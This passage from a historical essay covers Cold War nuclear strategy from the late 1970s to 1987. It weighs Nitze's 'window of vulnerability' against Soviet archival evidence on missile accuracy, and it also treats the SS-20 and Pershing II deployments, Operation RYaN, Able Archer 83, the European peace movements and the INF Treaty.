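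Pipes answered his critics in Commentary in 1986. He said the panel's task had been to explain Soviet strategy, which the agencies had neglected, and the panel had shown that Soviet planners did not share the American theory of deterrence. Later supporters also pointed to Warsaw Pact plans for a rapid offensive into Western Europe with nuclear weapons. These plans show that Soviet commanders prepared to win a war if one came, but Garthoff writes that the commanders always assumed the West would start it, just as Western planners assumed a Soviet attack.

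The panel had used Soviet weapons as evidence of what Soviet strategists believed. Pipes was right that errors about bombers do not settle what they believed, but without the Backfire and the submarine detector, the panel's case depends more on military writings and on the assumption that political leaders agreed with them.

### What Soviet officers said later

The Pentagon's interviews with former Soviet officials, which the defence contractor BDM published in a 1995 study, also covered Soviet thinking about nuclear war. The researchers concluded that the high command understood how devastating such a war would be and wanted to avoid one. They also found that Soviet planners had thought seriously about striking first if they believed an American attack was coming.

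General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on strategy for the Soviet General Staff, described a 1972 exercise in which officers told the Soviet leaders what would remain after an American first strike. They projected 80 million dead and armed forces reduced to a tiny fraction of their strength. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked the defence minister whether it was really only an exercise.

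This account, if accurate, is hard to reconcile with the panel's claim that the Soviet leadership had apparently concluded that nuclear war could be fought and won. It also suggests why the panel went wrong. Soviet manuals described how to win, as military manuals usually do, but the politicians who would have to give the order did not necessarily believe them.

The interviews are weaker evidence about whether Soviet leaders wanted superiority for other reasons. The researchers spoke mostly to soldiers and technical experts, many years after the events, and these men had reason to present their former government as cautious. They could describe plans and exercises better than the private hopes of Brezhnev and his colleagues. A leader who was terrified of nuclear war might still have wanted more missiles than the United States so that the Americans would back down in the next crisis.

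## The window of vulnerability, 1976–1983

Paul Nitze was more worried that the Soviet Union would win the next crisis without a nuclear war than that it would start one. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, he warned that Moscow was on course to gain, within about ten years, the kind of advantage he thought had decided the Cuban missile crisis. Supporters of his view used the term "window of vulnerability" for the years of greatest danger, from the early 1980s until new American missiles were ready.

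### Nitze's scenario

*The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a biography of him, reconstructs the argument from his articles, letters and speeches:

1. Soviet ICBMs destroy most of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles in their silos but spare American cities.
2. The Soviet Union still has enough missiles to destroy those cities.
3. The president still has submarines and bombers. He can use them against Soviet cities, whose people have already left or taken shelter, and lose American cities in return, or he can give in.
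4. Both governments can foresee this outcome, so Soviet leaders can press harder in any dispute and expect the president to back down before anyone fires.

The war itself could be very unlikely without spoiling the argument, because the last step requires only that both governments believe the first three.

Nitze measured the danger largely in throw-weight. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) defines this as the weight of what remains of a missile after the last booster stage has burned out and separated, including the warheads, the device that releases them towards their targets, and any decoys. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or larger ones. In 1983 Soviet ICBMs had about four times the throw-weight of American ones, according to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), a panel Reagan appointed under the retired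 general Brent Scowcroft.

### The arithmetic of destroying a silo

The first step depended on accuracy as well as throw-weight. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, took a Minuteman silo to withstand a blast pressure of up to 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi). A half-megaton warhead produces that pressure out to roughly 300 metres, its lethal radius against such a silo. If the warhead works, its chance of destroying the silo is:

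1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

When the CEP equals the lethal radius, the chance of success is by definition 50 per cent. Two independent warheads fail only if both miss, so if one has a chance *p* of success, two have a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)².

American analysts thought the best Soviet missiles of the early 1980s had a CEP of about 250 metres. Podvig found a figure of 370 metres in Soviet archives for the improved SS-18, the largest of them. Bunn and Tsipis calculated the percentages in the first column below, and the same method gives those in the second:

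| Half-megaton warheads against a 2,000 psi silo | CEP of 250 metres | CEP of 370 metres |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead, perfectly reliable | 63% | 37% |
| Two warheads, perfectly reliable | 86% | 60% |
| Two warheads, each 75% reliable | 72% | 47% |
| Silos left out of 1,000 in the last case | about 280 | about 530 |

An error of 120 metres in the estimated accuracy therefore changes the number of missiles expected to survive by about 250. Explosive power matters much less, since halving the CEP has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

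This method was public knowledge. Davis and Schilling (1973) had explained it in *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations* while trying to reconcile the estimates of surviving Minuteman missiles that experts gave in a 1969 debate on missile defence.

The formula assumes that warheads miss at random. In an attack with 2,000 warheads, random errors would largely average out. But a mistake in the map of a missile field, or in the model of the earth's gravity, would shift many warheads in the same direction. Bunn and Tsipis point out that the whole attack amounts to a single trial for those warheads. A shift of less than 100 metres would hardly matter, but planners could not rule out a larger one. They also had few test results. The United States typically fired a new ICBM 25 to 30 times in the first stages of deployment and then five to ten times a year.

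Aiming two warheads at each silo creates another problem, known as fratricide. The first explosion sucks up debris in winds of several hundred kilometres an hour, which can destroy a second warhead that arrives soon afterwards. If the attacker waits for the air to clear, the defender has time to launch any missile that survived the first explosion.

Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the American ICBMs, even if Soviet missiles were as accurate as American analysts estimated. Cautious American planners assumed that uncertainties would favour the attacker, but a cautious Soviet planner would have assumed the opposite, because he would be staking his country on the first attack of its kind.

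### What the Soviet records showed

In the mid-1970s, American intelligence agencies expected the next generation of Soviet missiles to appear in the early 1980s with an accuracy (CEP) of about 280 metres. In October 1977, Soviet crews began testing improved versions of their existing missiles. According to Podvig, American analysts apparently took these for the next generation and estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres.

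Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. The papers contain test results showing a circular error probable (CEP) of about 400 metres for one improved missile, and figures of roughly 350 to 430 metres for all three types. The original versions, in service when Nitze published his article, had a CEP of 650 to 700 metres. A half-megaton warhead with that accuracy has about a one-in-eight chance of destroying a Minuteman silo. Soviet missiles with a CEP of 220 metres did not enter service until 1988. In 1985, after the United States had spent billions of dollars on a new ICBM, American intelligence corrected its estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390.

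In 1981 the agencies estimated that a well-executed attack with two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman missiles, and about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates that in 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, the Soviet force could barely do the damage estimated for 1981.

His model is simple, but most of his assumptions favour the attacker. He assumes that 1,500 psi would destroy a Minuteman silo, that 85 per cent of Soviet missiles would work and that there would be no fratricide. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, while American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres from Soviet ones. He lacked the data to correct for the difference.

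Podvig concludes that the window "did not exist" and that the Soviet Union could never have destroyed most of the Minutemen. This is slightly too strong. Under his own assumptions, two half-megaton warheads with a CEP of 370 metres would have had an almost 60 per cent chance of destroying a silo. A large part of the Minuteman force was vulnerable by the mid-1980s, but far less than the 90 per cent that Nitze predicted. *The Nitze Scenario* concludes that the SS-18 did give the Soviet Union a first-strike capability, but it cites no accuracy data that would outweigh Podvig's.

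American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos, which made Moscow seem better able to survive an exchange. They thought the silos could withstand 5,000 psi, and in some cases 15,000 or more. Soviet records for 1979 list only 334 of 1,398 silos at 1,500 psi, the highest level, and 580 at 150 psi or less. In 1978 the agencies thought about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike, while Podvig estimates about 300 for 1979.

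### What the president would have had left

Nobody disputed the second step, because the Soviet Union would have had thousands of warheads left after attacking the silos. The third step was much more doubtful. In a letter to Senator Frank Church in September 1979, Nitze estimated that a Soviet attack would destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs, 35 per cent of submarine-launched missiles and half the bombers. American submarines carried about 5,000 warheads in 1983, so a 35 per cent loss would still have left more than 3,000. The agencies judged in 1980 that the submarines and bombers could still destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy by value.

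Nitze accepted that the president could retaliate but doubted that he would. He argued that submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, so the president could only attack cities, and the Soviet Union would then destroy American ones. Submarine missiles could, however, hit many other targets without great accuracy, including the air bases, ports, radars and concentrations of troops that Leitenberg lists. Attacking these would still kill many civilians and might lead to the loss of American cities, but it gave the president an option besides killing as many Soviet civilians as possible or surrendering.

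The claim that Soviet civilians would be safe was also weak. In July 1976 Nitze told Jimmy Carter, then the Democratic candidate for president, that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, later Carter's secretaries of state and defence, objected that this was a worst case based on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. Even 4.5 per cent was more than 11 million people. Evacuating the cities beforehand would also have taken time and been hard to hide, so the United States would have had a chance to put more bombers on alert and send more submarines to sea.

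Timing made it hard for the Soviet Union to destroy American bombers and ICBMs together. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast could reach bomber bases much sooner than Soviet ICBMs could reach the silos. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces noted that if both attacks were launched at once, the bomber bases would be hit more than 15 minutes before the silos, and the president could fire the Minutemen in between. If the submarines waited so that all the warheads arrived together, the launch of the Soviet ICBMs would give the bombers on alert time to take off.

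A president could also fire the Minutemen on warning alone, before any explosion, so that Soviet warheads would hit empty silos. This would cost little, but von Hippel argues in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (2024) that a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In October 1979 William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted the option withdrawn. He thought American warning systems were "just not good enough", and that the Minutemen would be aimed at Soviet silos that were already empty. The option still helped deter a deliberate attack, because a Soviet planner could not be sure that the president would wait.

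Nitze's scenario also requires the president to see the attack as limited. To destroy silos, warheads must explode near the ground, where they draw up earth that comes down as radioactive fallout. Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* cited detailed calculations to argue that any militarily significant attack of this kind would cause enough casualties to make the idea of a limited war meaningless.

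Brown had a similar argument with Nitze in August 1977. Nitze thought that 100 million Soviet and 70 million American casualties would be a distinctly different result from the reverse. Brown told Carter that he disagreed, because catastrophes of that size were hard to distinguish and the estimates were so uncertain.

### Coercion without war

The last step concerns what Soviet leaders would have dared to do. In June 1980 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that striking first could bring political gains only if the war remained a contest between weapons, which the side with more missiles left could win without losing its cities. He argued that no leader could count on that. Nitze thought this argument assumed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did, the error Team B had called mirror-imaging.

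Nitze's reply does not fully answer Jervis. Soviet leaders could have believed that a nuclear war was winnable in principle and still have doubted that an American president would refrain from retaliating after thousands of explosions on American soil. To exploit the threat, they had to be fairly sure of his restraint and expect him to fear an attack that might well fail.

Nitze saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as the kind of risk he had predicted. *The Nitze Scenario* instead favours the explanation that Brezhnev feared a pro-American government on the Soviet border and had given up on better relations with the West. The invasion also came when the improved Soviet missiles were only beginning to enter service. It is therefore weak evidence that a nuclear advantage made Moscow bold.

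Some people who rejected the scenario still took the exposed silos seriously. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote to Brzezinski in September 1978 that the scenarios were "highly implausible" but the problem of Minuteman vulnerability was "unpleasantly real". Nitze himself compared the situation to 1914, when the European powers depended on mobilising quickly and each felt forced to follow the others. That comparison is a reason to protect the missiles on both sides, whatever either government intends.

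### What the Soviet Union was trying to build

Podvig argues that the Soviet programme of the 1970s aimed mainly to build a force that could retaliate. Soviet designers built guidance systems that would let a missile launch about three minutes after an attack on its silo. From 1977 they used underground nuclear tests to find out how well missiles, warheads and electronics withstood radiation. They also worked for years on missiles that could move by road or rail, despite repeated failures.

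Accuracy received less attention. Between 1978 and 1980, Soviet engineers flight-tested a warhead that used radar to steer itself to its target, but the project was then shelved. Podvig thinks a government that wanted to destroy American silos would hardly have dropped it. He also found that Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and no increase for the rest of the decade. In 1981–82, American agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 10,000 by 1988.

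This evidence shows what Soviet engineers built more clearly than what political leaders wanted. A missile that can survive an attack is also useful to a government that plans to strike first and keep fighting. Podvig writes that better accuracy was a main goal of the improved missiles. Engineers also resumed work on the guided warhead in 1984, though the Soviet Union never deployed it. Kataev's papers contain no plan for a first strike, but as a defence industry adviser he may not have seen everything the General Staff wrote. Podvig thinks the momentum of the Soviet arms industry explains most of the programme. He does not claim that the programme was benign, and he thinks Moscow still wanted at least parity with the United States.

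### The Committee on the Present Danger and SALT II

In 1976 Nitze and other former officials founded the Committee on the Present Danger, named after a group that had campaigned for rearmament in 1950. Its members came from both parties and included Ronald Reagan. After some of them met President Carter on 4 August 1977, he wrote in his diary that they had insinuated "we were on the verge of catastrophe". He wanted advice that allowed for the possibility that Soviet leaders preferred a permanent peace to "suicidal nuclear war". Nitze thought such a war might not be suicidal for the side that struck first.

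Carter and Brezhnev signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It set equal limits on launchers until the end of 1985 and restricted the number of warheads on each missile, but it let the Soviet Union keep about 300 very large ICBMs. Nitze objected that it did not reduce Soviet throw-weight and would make Americans complacent. Carter expected the treaty to lead to deeper cuts in a later one and to make Congress more willing to pay for new weapons. Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber but supported cruise missiles, a new submarine missile and the MX, a large ICBM with ten warheads. He and Nitze therefore disagreed more about the treaty than about the need for new weapons.

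Shortly before the signing of SALT II, Vance asked Nitze whether the limit of ten warheads on each SS-18 was at least useful. Nitze said no, because the Soviet Union probably would not load more before the treaty expired. Podvig later found that Soviet designers had considered a version with as many as 38 warheads, although he thinks they may have dropped it as impractical.

Senators found it hard to judge Nitze's calculations because he supported them by citing officers who knew the secret American war plans, which members of Congress could not see. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter withdrew the SALT II treaty from Senate consideration. The United States still observed its limits until the date it would have expired.

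### Where to put the MX

The Pentagon wanted to protect the MX missile by hiding it, a version of an idea that Nitze had proposed in 1976. Von Hippel describes a plan to move 200 missiles among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special roads in Nevada and Utah. An attacker who did not know which shelters were occupied would have to aim at all of them. Aiming one warhead at each shelter would have used nearly every warhead on Soviet ICBMs in 1983.

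Nitze's shelters would work only if the Soviet Union did not build more warheads to overcome them, so they depended on limits like those in SALT II, which he opposed. The commission noted that without those limits, adding shelters might cost the United States as much as adding warheads cost the Soviet Union. With 38 warheads on each of its 308 heavy missiles, the Soviet Union would have had more than 11,000, enough to aim two at every shelter.

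People in Nevada and Utah did not want the shelters, and the plan failed. The Reagan administration then proposed putting 100 missiles in very strong silos close together, so that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy those behind them. The proposal relied on this effect, called fratricide, which nobody fully understood, and on silos that engineers had not yet shown they could build.

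In January 1983 Reagan asked Scowcroft's commission to find a solution. The commission reported in April that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all 1,047 American ICBM silos, but it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos anyway. It argued that silo vulnerability was "not a sufficiently dominant part of the overall problem", since bombers, submarines and the uncertainties of an attack would deter Moscow. Critics of Nitze's scenario had made much the same argument for years.

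The commission had other reasons for wanting the MX. Soviet ICBMs threatened American silos and command posts, while American missiles could threaten only a small share of similar Soviet targets. The commission feared that Soviet leaders might exploit this difference in a crisis. It also thought that cancelling the MX after spending more than $5 billion would suggest a lack of will and remove a reason for Moscow to negotiate. These were reasons to match and impress a rival, not ways to protect the silos. With ten warheads, the MX was also a more attractive target than the three-warhead Minuteman III it replaced.

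The commission tried to limit the danger. It said 100 MX missiles would carry too few warheads to attack all the Soviet silos, and it wanted the United States to develop a small ICBM with a single warhead for the 1990s. An attacker would have to use at least one warhead for every warhead it destroyed, and a small missile would be easier to move. The United States never deployed the small missile. It put 50 MX missiles in Minuteman silos, beginning in 1986, and in 1990 introduced the Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to threaten silos.

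Von Hippel writes that these two missiles opened a real window of vulnerability for Soviet ICBMs, and that Moscow responded by making many of its missiles mobile. The Soviet Union had begun developing its main road-mobile and rail-mobile missiles in 1977 and 1979, so the American deployments cannot have started those programmes. But the deployments made Soviet silos less safe, which gave Moscow another reason to keep building mobile missiles.

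## The SS-20, NATO's 1979 decision and the war scare of 1983

Nitze and his critics argued about missiles that could reach the other superpower. The Soviet Union also had several hundred shorter-range missiles that could reach Western Europe. They were of the two types Khrushchev had chosen for Cuba, and in 1976 the Soviet Union began replacing them with a new missile that Western governments called the SS-20.

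### Why Moscow built the SS-20

| | SS-4 | SS-5 | SS-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service from | 1959 | 1961 | 1976 |
| Range | about 2,000 km | about 4,000 km | about 5,000 km |
| Warheads | 1 | 1 | 3, each with its own target |
| Launcher | fixed | fixed | mobile |

Soviet planners saw the SS-20 as an overdue replacement for older missiles. Crews needed hours to load the older missiles with liquid fuel, and fired them from fixed sites that NATO could find and hit. The SS-20 used solid fuel and travelled on a large truck, so its crew could hide it in a forest and launch it at short notice. By Schelling's reasoning, a missile that can survive an attack gives its owner less reason to fire early in a crisis.

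Soviet planners also had several enemies to consider. The SALT agreements did not limit British or French nuclear forces, or American aircraft in Europe that could bomb Soviet territory. China had nuclear weapons too, and the Soviet Union stationed about a third of its SS-20s in Asia.

NATO governments worried about the same features that appealed to Moscow. They could not reliably find a mobile launcher, and the new missile was accurate enough to threaten airfields, ports and nuclear stores. By the end of 1983 they counted 378 launchers with 1,134 warheads. The programme was a buildup as well as a modernization, because the number of Soviet warheads in this class had roughly doubled since the mid-1970s even though the number of missiles had fallen. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, called the programme a reckless venture in his memoirs and wrote that the arms industry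 had pressed it on his predecessors.

### Schmidt and the defence of Europe

In a lecture in London in October 1977, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, argued that SALT was making the superpowers' long-range forces equal, so that each side's forces cancelled out the other's. He said this would make any Soviet lead in weapons within Europe, nuclear or conventional, matter more than it had when the United States was far ahead in long-range forces. Schmidt did not name the SS-20, and he wanted both sides to restore the balance through arms control if possible.

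Strategists called the danger he described decoupling, meaning the separation of Europe's defence from America's. If Moscow threatened Hamburg in a dispute over Berlin, NATO could use its short-range nuclear weapons, many of which would explode on German soil, or the United States could attack the Soviet Union with ICBMs, which would put American cities at risk. A president might refuse to do either, and a West German chancellor who expected this might give in to Moscow. Nitze's scenario had the same logic, but in it the president gave in rather than the chancellor.

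The SS-20 changed less than this argument suggests. Soviet missiles had been able to destroy Hamburg since 1959, and American submarine missiles assigned to NATO could already hit targets in the Soviet Union. Schmidt's underlying doubt was whether an American president would give the order to fire, and new missiles could not resolve it.

### The decision of December 1979

On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers agreed to install 572 American missiles in Europe, with the first due in late 1983. NATO's communiqué specifies 108 launchers for the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that would replace shorter-range Pershings in West Germany. The other 464 were ground-launched cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly low for up to about 2,500 kilometres. These would go to Britain, Italy, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. Each missile would carry one warhead. The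 ministers also offered to negotiate limits on American and Soviet missiles of this kind, so people called the plan the dual-track decision.

The missiles were meant to tie the United States to a war in Europe. They would be American weapons on European soil, able to reach Soviet territory, and an advancing Soviet army might force the president to choose between firing them and losing them. Hansard records a speaker in the House of Lords saying in June 1979 that NATO needed only a fairly small number and not a "mirror-image" of Soviet forces.

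The offer to negotiate had a different purpose. NATO's short summary of the decision, *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979), describes the arms control effort as a way "to obviate the need for such deployments". The offer also helped the West German, Belgian and Dutch governments defend an unpopular plan.

These two aims were hard to reconcile. If the American missiles were there only to balance the SS-20, both sides could give up their missiles together, but if they were there to assure Europe of American help, Europe would still need them after the SS-20s were gone. NATO ministers argued from balance when they met in October 1981, saying that the imbalance in the Soviet Union's favour had worsened since the 1979 decision (Hansard, 1981).

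In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s everywhere. Soviet leaders refused to give up deployed missiles in return for ones NATO had not yet deployed, and they wanted British and French forces counted in any agreement. In July 1982 Nitze, now the chief American negotiator, worked out a private compromise with his Soviet counterpart. Each side would be allowed 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. Both governments rejected the compromise.

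### Why the Pershing II alarmed Moscow

A cruise missile would take hours to reach a distant Soviet target, but a Pershing II would take minutes. The National Interest's *In 1983, Russia and America Came to the Brink of a Nuclear World War III* gives the Pershing II's flight time to Moscow as five to six minutes. That is probably too short, because a ballistic missile on the most efficient path needs about ten minutes to fly about 1,800 kilometres, the Pershing II's official range. Moscow was slightly beyond that range from the West German bases, although Soviet officials claimed that the missile could reach it.

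Even a ten-minute flight was about twenty minutes shorter than an ICBM's. The Pershing II's warhead used radar to steer itself to within a few tens of metres of its target. The planned 108 missiles could not destroy some 1,400 Soviet ICBMs, but they might kill the leaders or destroy the command posts that would order retaliation. Yurii Votintsev, who commanded Soviet missile defences, said the new weapons would be a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn’t* found that Soviet and East European officials also feared that accurate new American missiles would destroy most Soviet weapons and that Reagan's proposed missile defences would stop the rest.

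Soviet fears resembled American fears of a window of vulnerability. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the East German security chief in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate against us without starting a war", much the same plan that Nitze had attributed to Moscow.

### Operation RYaN

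The KGB nevertheless began watching for a surprise attack. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), Andropov warned a secret meeting of Soviet officials in May 1981 about the Reagan administration's preparations. The intelligence project that followed was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Many senior Soviet officers remembered the German invasion of 1941, which had caught Soviet forces unprepared.

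RYaN was based on the idea that no government could prepare for nuclear war without disturbing its normal routine. KGB officers abroad had instructions to look for full car parks at government offices, officials leaving dinners early, blood drives, museums packing collections and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. Analysts in Moscow hoped to use a computer to assess the reports together.

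Many of these signs also occur in peacetime. Soviet-bloc intelligence services did not complete the final list until 1986, and it had 292 items. If each sign appeared by chance in one week out of twenty, analysts would see about 15 in an average week even when nobody was preparing for war. They would need to know how often each sign normally occurred to tell whether 15 was a lot.

The way the KGB gathered reports made this problem worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, recalled that officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Moscow could then take these reports as confirming the fears that had led it to ask for them.

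How much RYaN influenced Soviet leaders in 1983 is uncertain. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a related computer model that used 40,000 military, political and economic factors to compare Soviet and American power. It put Soviet power in 1984 at 45 per cent of American power. Miles found that RYaN was still a research project, and that many of the officials involved doubted it would work. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Soviet leaders would therefore have been unlikely to launch missiles because of RYaN. But in February 1983 the KGB had already sent some of its overseas posts a list of signs of an attack, so its officers were looking for them before the system was finished.

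Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982. In June 1983 he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that the superpowers were approaching a "dangerous 'red line'" of war through miscalculation, according to Harriman's notes, which the National Security Archive (2013) published. He called this danger their common foe. Andropov thus feared both American coercion and a war that neither side intended.

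### Able Archer 83

Relations worsened that autumn. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September a new Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his view.

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In that year's scenario, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on East European cities and, when these failed to stop the advance, with an all-out attack. The staff rehearsed the nuclear phase from 7 to 11 November. Jones and colleagues list features that might have worried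 Soviet observers, including new release procedures, simulated moves through every level of alert, and aircraft leaving their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

Some Soviet air units responded by preparing for combat. Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, described their activity in a 1989 letter that the State Department later reprinted. On 2 November Soviet commanders in East Germany ordered fighter-bomber regiments to arm one squadron each and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment obeyed, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. In December Perroots received an American intelligence report that the Soviet 4th Air Army, the force in Poland, had also prepared for "immediate use of nuclear weapons".

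During the exercise, Perroots knew only about the East German part of the alert. When his commander asked whether to raise American readiness, he advised waiting because he saw too little evidence for raising it. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the rest. An American alert would have given Soviet officers further evidence of an attack, the kind of mutual alarm that Schelling had described.

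### The dispute over how close it came to war

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. They argued that Moscow had put only selected air units on higher alert, which made little sense if it expected a NATO attack. They regarded much of the Soviet talk of war as propaganda to turn Western opinion against the new missiles.

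In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had asked for the Team B exercise, rejected this confidence. Its staff had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It thought Soviet military leaders might have been seriously concerned that Able Archer was cover for a real attack, although it found the depth of that concern hard to gauge. It also criticised analysts for assuming that the Kremlin knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war. Team B had also accused analysts of assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans, but it believed they were missing Soviet ambition rather than Soviet fear.

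Miles argues that the board and many later writers relied too heavily on Western sources and on Gordievsky, whose claim that the exercise caused a panic lacks support in the available archives. East German military intelligence knew the scenario in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting after the loss of the Korean airliner, but its meetings on 15 and 24 November dealt mainly with domestic matters. Several senior officers later denied that anyone had expected an attack. Danilevich, the General Staff strategist who had described Brezhnev's trembling hand, remembered great tension in 1983 but "never a 'war scare'".

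This is strong evidence that the Soviet leadership was not preparing to strike first, but it explains the air units' alert less convincingly. Miles says that the alert ended on 9 November, just as NATO's staff began to rehearse nuclear strikes, and that frightened commanders would hardly have ended it then. But the American report that Perroots cited dates the alert in Poland from 2 to 11 November, and Jones and colleagues write that most Soviet military flights remained suspended until the 10th. Soviet commanders had another reason for extra readiness, since 7 November was a national holiday.

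Soviet military and KGB records that might settle the question remain closed, and American records are incomplete. According to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025), the State Department removed papers about the episode from a history it had already published. The available evidence shows that Soviet crews prepared nuclear weapons during a NATO nuclear exercise while American commanders knew only part of what was happening, but it does not show that the Soviet Union came close to launching an attack. An accident or an American counter-alert could have been dangerous even if nobody in the Politburo expected war.

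A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should reassure them. In a speech in January 1984 he called for better relations, but this change of tone did not delay the deployment of the missiles. His former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later denied that the war scare had caused the change, saying Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second.

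### The peace movements

Millions of Europeans worried that a crisis, a mistake or a local conflict could turn their countries into a nuclear battlefield. In April 1980 the historian E. P. Thompson and other campaigners launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament, which blamed both alliances and called for a continent without nuclear weapons from Poland to Portugal. Its supporters feared a shared catastrophe, so they opposed the SS-20 as well as the American missiles.

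About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981. In December 1982 about 30,000 women surrounded Greenham Common, a British base for cruise missiles, and in October 1983 about half a million people marched in The Hague. More than four million West Germans eventually signed the Krefeld Appeal, which asked their government to withdraw its consent to the American missiles but made no similar demand about the SS-20. East Germany secretly financed a small party that helped launch the appeal. That may explain some of its wording, but foreign money cannot explain such large protests in so many countries.

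The protesters failed to stop the missiles. In 1983 voters in West Germany and Britain elected governments that supported deployment. Schmidt had lost office in October 1982, and his Social Democratic Party turned against the missiles a year later. The first cruise missiles reached Greenham Common on 14 November 1983. On 22 November the West German parliament approved deployment of the Pershing II, and the next day Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on these missiles. The Soviet Union then placed more nuclear missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

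The movements had more influence on how governments presented the missiles and how quickly they deployed them. Reagan offered to give up the whole American force if the Soviet Union did the same. This answered a demand that many West German Social Democrats had already made, and it helped allied governments argue that they wanted disarmament. Dutch governments repeatedly postponed their decision. In May 1984 NZPA-AP's *Euro missile debate takes centre stage* reported that the Dutch were still wavering and that NATO's secretary-general thought the issue threatened the alliance's unity. The Netherlands agreed in November 1985 to accept its 48 cruise missiles, but none had arrived when the superpowers agreed to abolish them.

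### The INF Treaty and who deserves credit for it

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were based. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The two governments, which had failed in 1963 to agree on even a few inspections a year, now let each other's inspectors visit their bases, watch the destruction of missiles and keep a permanent post outside one missile plant in each country. The treaty did not affect ICBMs or submarine-launched missiles, which carried most of the two countries' long-range warheads.

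Supporters of the 1979 decision credit NATO's firmness for the treaty, which closely resembled the offer Moscow had refused in 1981. By 1987 NATO had deployed more than 400 missiles that it could trade away. Gorbachev wrote that the treaty had removed a pistol from the Soviet Union's head, which suggests that the Pershing II gave him a reason to bargain. But the deployments did not in themselves make Soviet leaders want an exchange, since Moscow first responded by ending the talks and adding missiles of its own.

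A second explanation is that Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. He wanted to reduce the burden of military spending and doubted that more missiles made his country safer. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that any agreement on these missiles also limit Reagan's missile defences. He then accepted a treaty that left out British and French forces and required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. He also agreed to include the shorter-range SS-23 missile, over some of his generals' objections.

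An essay on the website E-IR credits the European peace movements and the change in Soviet leadership with defusing the crisis. The movements made it harder for Western governments to reject an agreement to remove all the missiles, even when some officials in NATO countries wanted to keep a few to tie the United States to Europe. They also gave Gorbachev a Western public that would welcome his concessions. But the largest demonstrations were in 1981 and 1983, when Soviet leaders had reason to hope that protest would stop the missiles without any concession from them. Andropov still refused to give up the SS-20, despite the protests and the coming deployments.

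## Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative

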